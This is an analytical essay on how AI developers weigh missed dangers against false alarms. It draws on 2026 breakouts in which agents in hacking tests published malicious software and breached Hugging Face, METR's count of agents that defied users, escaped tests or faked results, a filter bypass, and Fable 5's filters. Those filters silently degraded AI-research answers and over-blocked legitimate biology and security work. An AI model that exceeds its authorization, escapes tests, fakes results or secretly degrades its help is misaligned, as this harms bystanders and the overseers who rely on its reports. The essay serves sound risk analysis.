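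In another experiment, researchers replayed the point at which Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious software, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as it had without them. It reliably decided against publishing only when the researchers told it outright that the system was real. So a sealed test would have prevented the harm, but the model's conduct was also at fault. The UK AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorized actions in a separate test where it was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

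Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious, but they had produced a weak sign of one. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behavior.

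That was implicitly a choice between risking a miss and risking a false alarm. If the lower score had been noise, acting on it would have given customers a less useful model for no benefit. A developer that thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm would probably have paid for more testing before accepting that the score was noise.

### Harm before release

A trigger that applies at release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The framework's rule on safeguards during development did not apply either, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

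A model can be more dangerous in testing than after release. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the company's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three breaches it studied in depth. But the filters would also have blocked the tests, because they react to the instructions for a hacking exercise before the model acts. Developers who want to measure hacking ability therefore have to rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

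These cases contradict the simple release rule's assumption that testing is harmless. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. Better isolation should greatly lower that rate. But a high loss ratio can require tens of thousands of trials, and if those trials involve capable agents working for hours, the calculation should include the danger from testing.

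Much of the damage fell on people who had no say in the tests. Hugging Face employees worked around the clock to deal with a breach, and the company advised its users to replace their access credentials. Other people had their records downloaded by Opus 4.7. OpenAI also lost training time when it paused some runs, but it had chosen to run the tests and stood to gain from the results. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from a miss, unless the law makes it pay for everyone else's.

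### What survivable misses can show

The harm in all these cases was limited, and nowhere near the scale that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. Some of it was irreversible, because companies can replace credentials and rebuild servers but can't take back copied data. Someone could reasonably conclude that a typical miss does far less harm than developers' policies suggest, and that the loss ratio should be lower.

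That conclusion requires the known misses to be a large enough and fair sample of all misses, including future ones. There are seven known misses: one from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, and one each from Meta and Google. If 35% of such incidents led to catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing seven in a row without one. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even on the generous assumption that all 44 were comparable misses and none led to catastrophe, the same calculation would allow a catastrophe rate of up to about 6.6%. At $100 billion of damage per catastrophe, the expected harm from a miss could be as high as $6.6 billion.

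The record may also be biased, because nobody would be left to record a miss that killed everyone. People can only read about misses that humanity survived. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that breakouts never end the world and that each has a 50% chance of ending it. After seven survived breakouts, ordinary reasoning favors the first theory by 128 to 1. The objection is that survivors would have seen seven survived breakouts under either theory, so the odds should stay even. The disagreement is over whether people's own survival counts as evidence or is merely a condition for asking the question.

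This argument applies only to disasters that leave no observers. An attack that killed 10,000 people would leave many, as would most of the catastrophes that developers plan for. The absence of such an attack is therefore evidence about how dangerous misses are, though weak evidence with so few cases. A biased record also doesn't show that misses are dangerous, so people are left with whatever estimate they had before.

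There are more ordinary reasons to distrust the sample. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases, yet the first victims it contacted had noticed nothing, so the record could easily be missing a model or a criminal that tried to hide. Someone using a model to prepare a biological attack might not appear in it for years. The models in these tests were also looking for flags, so their breaches are poor evidence of how much harm a person could do on purpose with the same model.

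Future models will also be more capable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also argued against waiting for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal testing standards. A more hopeful view is that small failures will come first and give developers time to make repairs. Some evidence supports this view. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. But developers can learn from a small failure only if they find it, and Anthropic didn't find its January breach until August, after releasing Mythos 5.

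## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, restricted without proof of danger

The breakouts of 2026 were misses. A year earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each knowingly risked a false alarm by applying the safeguards meant for a dangerous model before knowing whether its model was dangerous, a practice called precautionary activation. Both companies feared that someone with little training could use the model to make a biological weapon. Both released the model anyway, so a false alarm would burden users with extra safeguards but not deprive them of the product. Researchers have since measured how much models of that generation help beginners in a real laboratory, so the decisions can be checked against later evidence.

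### The two decisions

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released every model at level 2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. One trigger for level 3 is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below this trigger, but the model had improved on proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close. It decided in advance to put its next most advanced model under level 3, whether or not it had established the need, so that the protections would be ready and it could start fixing their faults.

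That model was Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed level 3, but had not determined that it did, and said it might return to level 2 after more testing. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come near the level 3 threshold.

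The main new safeguard was a set of filters, separate language models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, multi-step assistance more than single facts anyone can look up, and it offered exemptions to vetted scientists. To prevent theft, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, because a model's weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection gives staff time to notice the theft. Anthropic expected the filters to use moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests. The blocking later became a serious enough problem that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an 85% cut in biology-related interruptions.

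OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user, on 17 July 2025. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its "High" trigger. It treated the model as High anyway. The test results were mixed:

| Test | ChatGPT Agent's result | Point of comparison |
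|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the OpenAI models tested | Below the median expert's score of 42% |
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 correct | 1.5 correct on average for o3 |
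| Obtaining a pathogen by evading a control | Partly successful | Avoided an error that tended to stop earlier models |

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

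OpenAI argued for caution because its previous models were already close to the trigger, and several recent improvements that each looked minor could together push a model past it. Small increases in risk can add up in the same way when developers judge open-weight models only by their marginal risk.

### Where the burden of proof lies

Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for models that had reached a trigger, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it, so uncertainty led to safeguards. OpenAI's system card describes its decision more as a precaution than as a requirement, but the effect was the same. OpenAI used the standard again in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model.

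Whether a developer requires proof of danger or proof of safety can matter more than the evidence. By the release rule, a developer that restricts a model only once it is 95% sure the model is dangerous is acting as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. One that restricts every model unless it is 95% sure the model is safe is acting as though a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Both demand 95% confidence, but their loss ratios differ by a factor of 361. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" implies a high loss ratio but not a specific one, because it leaves open how sure the company has to be.

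A "cannot rule out" standard also needs a test that could rule the danger out. Written biology tests used to do this, because a model that scored far below experts was unlikely to be much help to anyone. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Such a score doesn't prove that a model can help a beginner make a virus, but it can't rule that out either. Without a better test, the developer would have to apply the safeguards to every later model, even if the model wasn't dangerous.

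### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a test of this better kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The team, mostly from the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, with the safety filters off.

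Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The work resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

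Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

The AI group did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. On 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

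The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their cells.

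The result surprised people who had thought hard about the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions on many topics.

| Median prediction for completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
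| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to at least double the completion rate. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them.

### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a very large effect. The study gave beginners biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

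The study was smaller than the trial. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. The comparison with experts also favored the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Even so, the lower end of the range is well above no effect.

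The most likely explanation for the difference is that a model can answer a question about an experiment for a beginner, but the beginner still has to do most of the experiment. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the people using them, so a beginner could gain a lot by copying the answer. In a laboratory, the beginner still has to keep the cells free of contamination and work out what went wrong when they die. High scores on written tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can help a beginner make a weapon. They are still useful evidence because making a weapon also requires planning, and almost 90% of participants with AI reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

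### What nine successes can show

The laboratory trial was too small to show that the models of 2025 were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that only nine people in the whole trial finished. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 9.1%, and the headline result would have been that AI might help.

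The researchers calculated afterward that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are catch rates, so they fit into the worked example from the first section. Suppose that a dangerous model is one that doubles a beginner's odds, that 5% of models are dangerous, and that the trial wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A null result then lowers the chance of danger only from 5% to 3.4%, which is still too high for release without safeguards if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If only a tripling counts as dangerous, the chance falls to 1.5%, and the developer can release the model. (This treats the result as simply positive or negative. The actual counts, with slightly fewer successes in the AI group, are somewhat stronger evidence of safety.)

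So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does little to rule out a moderate one. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. They were students working for an hourly wage and a bonus, and a determined attacker might persist for much longer than eight weeks. Some of these differences make the trial easier than a real attempt and others make it harder, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

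Timing is another limitation. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during it. The trial took a team of four more than a year and $1.9 million, whereas a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still meaningful. Between trials, developers would release models based on the quicker tests alone and tighten safeguards if a trial revealed a problem. The co-author acknowledges that this works only if a release can be reversed, which rules it out for open-weight models like gpt-oss.

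### Were they false alarms?

The restriction on Opus 4 was probably a false alarm, at least for laboratory skills. Beginners used this model and its strongest rivals for eight weeks without filters, and at every stage the number who succeeded was little or no higher than a modest benefit would produce. It is hard to call that significant assistance in producing a weapon. But Anthropic's trigger also covers obtaining and deploying one, which the trial did not examine.

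The evidence on ChatGPT Agent is thinner. Hong and colleagues do not list it among the models they provided. Its advantage over o3 was in searching many sources and carrying out tasks online, abilities that would matter most for planning an attack and acquiring materials. Its classification could also have been a false alarm, but the trial can't show whether it was.

Even if both were false alarms, the decisions may have been right, because the companies had to make them without knowing whether the models were dangerous. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did.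 If an outbreak does $1 trillion of damage, the extra 0.4 percentage points amount to roughly $4 billion of expected harm in a year.

Suppose that in May 2025 there was a 10% chance that AI gave beginners this much help, and that filters on one company's model would have prevented a tenth of the resulting harm, or $400 million. By the release rule, the filters were worth having as long as they would impose less than about $44 million a year on Anthropic and its users if the model was harmless. The 10% and the tenth are invented, and the forecasters were describing what they would infer from a trial, not the harm that AI would cause. But the example shows how a precaution can be worth taking even when the danger probably isn't there. The same evidence would not have justified withholding Opus 4 for a year, which would probably have imposed losses far above $44 million.

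Another reason to act early was that filters take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have none ready when the proof arrives. The METR essay recommends building them beforehand, partly because using them on real traffic helps the developer reduce false positives. But the time filters take to develop is a poor reason to keep restrictions indefinitely. A developer that never later tests whether a precaution was necessary will leave unnecessary restrictions in place and won't find out how many false alarms it has had.

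The forecasters revised their views only slightly after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics of the laboratory trial think it measured the wrong thing by testing novices. People with training know what to ask, can recognize a bad answer and already have the manual skills, so they should benefit from a model's knowledge before beginners do. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years. The critics also note that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and that the FBI concluded a senior biodefense researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

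In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among them. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so some of these cases could be false alarms.

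The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one American in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, there would be about 300 such people, but only a one in five chance that they included any of the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. Slightly raising those 300 people's chances of success could then matter more than greatly raising the chances of an expert who probably doesn't exist. This assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to kill on that scale and that their attempts would do no more damage, and at least the second assumption seems wrong.

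Both groups are worth testing, but the critics are right about the order. A trigger that depends on tests of novices will tend to fire late, so a developer that relies on it alone will miss more dangerous models than it may realize. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly in skill. Researchers could account for differences in skill by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results. They would still have to decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before, and supervise research that could itself be dangerous.

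### The zone of ambiguity and intermediate warnings

With Opus 4, Anthropic was in what it later called the "zone of ambiguity", where tests cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high. The difficulty of acting in that zone contributed to Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy in 2026.

A model can stay in the zone for a long time, because the triggers describe an outcome that nobody can ethically test. Arguing that a model has crossed a trigger requires evidence about every stage of the process, while arguing that it hasn't requires only one stage where it seems to fail. If safeguards apply only once a model is found to have crossed, gaps in the evidence will always favor leaving it unrestricted. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the same gaps favor restricting it.

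One proposed remedy is to keep the existing triggers and add warning levels below them. Each level would correspond to a bottleneck, such as how long a task takes or how often a person has to correct the model, and the developer would commit in advance to a response to reaching it. Evidence about part of the process would then be enough to require some action, and the developer would have less room to reinterpret a result it disliked.

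In the laboratory trial, the AI group might have crossed a warning threshold based on the time needed for cell culture, even though it did no better on the whole sequence. That could have justified closer monitoring or a larger trial, but hardly a delay.

More warning levels would also mean more false alarms. If researchers tested 22 independent steps, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 68% chance that at least one would flag a model that gave no help. The chance would be lower in a real trial because the steps overlap. Intermediate levels are therefore a good idea only if the early ones lead to mild responses, or if several must be triggered together before the developer does anything disruptive.

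### The latest models

By late 2026 both companies treated their best models as able to help beginners, and were less certain whether the models could help experts. Anthropic now uses two triggers for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a new one. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 put them below CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. CB-1 also remained hard to assess. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

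Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the trigger for new weapons in August. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2 but found the evidence thin. The judgment may have rested on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which would make the test more likely to miss a dangerous model. They were also troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological findings, although it had let outsiders examine other risks. In November, Anthropic offered the next version in two forms with the same underlying model.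 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High is one level below Critical, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent the same rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical, and some of the newer, exploratory tests cover work that only experts do. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which it must invent new methods in computational biology.

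SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Its most important finding was that an early version of the model, unlike earlier models, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when the external filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

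## Claude Fable 5's filters and what false alarms cost users and staff

The filters on Claude Opus 4 covered a narrow range of biology requests, so most users had little reason to notice them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered whole fields of work. Many people encountered these filters and complained, which makes Fable 5 a good test of the claim that false alarms do little harm.

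A filter screens individual requests rather than whole models, so a false alarm is a harmless request it blocks and a miss is a harmful one it lets through.

### A deliberately broad filter

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, but with filters, because Anthropic had considered an earlier model of this class too good at finding software flaws for general release. The filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a filter fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that these "fallbacks" happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

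Anthropic knew that many of the blocked requests would be harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filters.

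For most users, releasing the model with a broad filter was better than delaying it. Programmers got a better model in June instead of later in the summer. Biologists mostly got answers from Opus 4.8, which was already available, so they were little worse off than if Anthropic had waited. The broad filter looks bad only when compared with a precise one, which Anthropic didn't yet have.

### The hidden limit on AI research

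Anthropic handled requests about building highly capable AI differently. If a user asked for help with something such as the system for training a large model, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that this affected about 0.03% of traffic.

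AI researchers were furious, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic apologized and reversed it the day after the launch. These requests now go to an Opus model, with a notice. The system card, as revised on 11 June, describes the limit as no longer different in kind from the other safeguards.

Hiding a limit means that people trying to get around it can't easily tell whether they have succeeded, but honest users also can't tell when it affects them. A researcher whose experiment fails might abandon a good idea without knowing that the limit had made the model's help worse. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the developer loses its best source of information about the filter's mistakes and will probably think the filter is more accurate than it is.

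*Behold Mythos!* objected to the limit even with a notice, and compared it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. An AI company normally annoys a customer and gains nothing when it blocks a harmless request. If the request would have helped a rival build a better model, the company may gain from blocking it, and so has less reason to avoid the mistake. That is a good reason to have outsiders check this filter's error rate. Anthropic may still have acted in good faith, because AI that speeds up AI research is one of the dangers companies test for.

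### How the filters changed

The filters soon became stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the government approved this on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

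Anthropic's investigation found that several weaker models identified the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and the suspension was largely a false alarm, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

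Anthropic then loosened the filters in stages, as it described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and other announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity filter | More false alarms in routine coding, with no rate given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
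| Around 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches and may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches | 74.6% on a science benchmark, against 75.3% for the same model with lighter filters |

These figures can't be combined into an overall error rate because each has a different base. The August announcement applied the 85% to all biology fallbacks, but the September one applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model, so professional biologists may have noticed little improvement.

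The 60% figure also reflects Anthropic's decision to allow a kind of work that it had previously blocked. Some of the reduction may simply have undone the tightening in July. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's filters were still more likely to fire than those on Claude Opus 5.

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their benchmark scores is another measure of the safeguards' effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap for version 5.2, from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is only 0.7 points, but it comes from a different test. In September Anthropic gave that test a standard error of about four points, so this gap could easily be chance.

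Outsiders can also measure how often the filters raise false alarms. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on harmless multiple-choice exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control. The paper describes its rates as a snapshot that may not stay accurate, because Anthropic can retune the filter on its own servers without changing the model.

### Five hundred false alarms for one harmful request

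Anthropic has published more precise error rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, reported that the filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported figures of 0.05% and about 1% for a newer system. That system runs a check that needs little computing power on every exchange, partly by reading the model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter.

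Even at a rate of 0.05%, the filter blocks about 500 of every million harmless requests. If one request in a million is harmful and the filter catches it, there are 500 false alarms for each correct block. At the 2025 rate there would be 3,800. In the worked example of model testing, most alarms were false because safe models outnumbered dangerous ones nineteen to one. Misuse is far rarer than that, so nearly all the blocks made by even an excellent filter will be false alarms.

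Such a filter can still be worthwhile, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a false alarm costs a user $5 in lost time, so 500 of them cost $2,500. Suppose also that the one harmful request would have had a one in a million chance of leading to a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100,000. The filter is then worth having as long as it blocks fewer than 20,000 harmless requests per million, or 2%. If a fallback to a slightly weaker model costs the user only $1, the limit rises to 10%. But if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, the expected loss is $100, and even a filter that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests is not worth its cost at either price. Of these numbers, the chance of catastrophe is the hardest to estimate.

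Fable 5's rate of "fewer than 5%" counts sessions, while the 0.05% figure counts requests, so the gap of up to a hundredfold between them is not a like-for-like comparison. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the filter, about 4.9% of 100-request sessions would include at least one block. Fable 5's filters were certainly broader than the earlier ones, but we can't tell how much broader from these two figures.

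### Whose requests get blocked

A low average rate of false alarms can still place a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose biologists send 1,000 of every million harmless requests, and half of the 500 false alarms fall on them. The filter then blocks a quarter of the biologists' requests and only about 0.025% of everyone else's. Likewise, the hidden limit on AI research affects 0.03% of all traffic, but that could be a large share of one profession's work.

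Anthropic deliberately concentrated the burden of Fable 5's filters on security professionals. In July it published a list of the security work the filters were meant to block, including penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems, at the client's request, to find weaknesses), red-teaming and bug bounties. The company acknowledged that security professionals do this work daily. It meant to allow other defensive tasks, such as fixing known flaws and analyzing malicious software, and considered any blocks on those to be mistakes.

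In biology, the August update still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Filtering is difficult here, and Anthropic gives two examples of research where a request for help could look like the early stages of a weapon. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom.

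Some blocks had no such excuse. A disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, Mike Famulare, reported an automatic switch to another model, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. (The headline is misleading, because the 5% covers fallbacks of every kind.)

Anthropic's terminology makes the burden on professionals harder to see. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the filter is "not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question about growing a virus and the filter intervenes as designed, the researcher gets a weaker model, but this doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic could therefore reduce its false-positive rate to zero while virologists remained unable to use Fable for their work.

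### The running costs of filters

The published computing costs leave out most of the staff's work. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, listed several internal burdens in February 2026: building the safeguards into products, handling customer complaints and exemption requests, and coordinating with partners.

In the month before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. This affected customers who never triggered a filter. After complaints, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies on a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

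Most of this work is needed no matter how accurate the filter is, so a better filter would reduce only the complaints. The other work that the transferred staff could have done may matter more than their salaries. If some of them would otherwise have worked on isolating test environments, for example, a false alarm about one danger could make it more likely that another is missed. This is plausible, especially after the breakouts of 2026, but nobody has shown that it happened.

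### Testing the safeguard-fatigue argument

Critics of broad safeguards argue that people tire of them, and that this fatigue eventually makes everyone less safe. The evidence for this varies greatly with who is said to be tired and how they respond.

Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the Fable 5.1 launch as a response to customers' concerns, so the complaints apparently had some influence. Loosening the safeguards made people less safe only if the newly permitted work is dangerous. Anthropic argues that looking for software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and it still blocks Fable from writing code to exploit those flaws.

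There is much less evidence that users leave for other models. The best example is Hugging Face, whose staff switched to an open-weight model when commercial filters blocked their analysis of the July attack. That was one urgent task, and doesn't show that the company stopped using commercial models. Fable's fallback sends users to another Anthropic model, which gives them less reason to go to a competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model. A developer with the best model can probably raise more false alarms than its rivals can without losing users. Anthropic could check whether customers who often trigger the filters leave sooner than similar customers who rarely do.

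Exemptions have grown. Anthropic let some users bypass the filters under the protections it introduced with Opus 4, after checking their organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. By November 2026 it had formal programs for security and the life sciences, and had recently expanded them. But Anthropic had announced at Fable 5's launch that it would widen access, so the growth could reflect that plan rather than a concession to users tired of false alarms.

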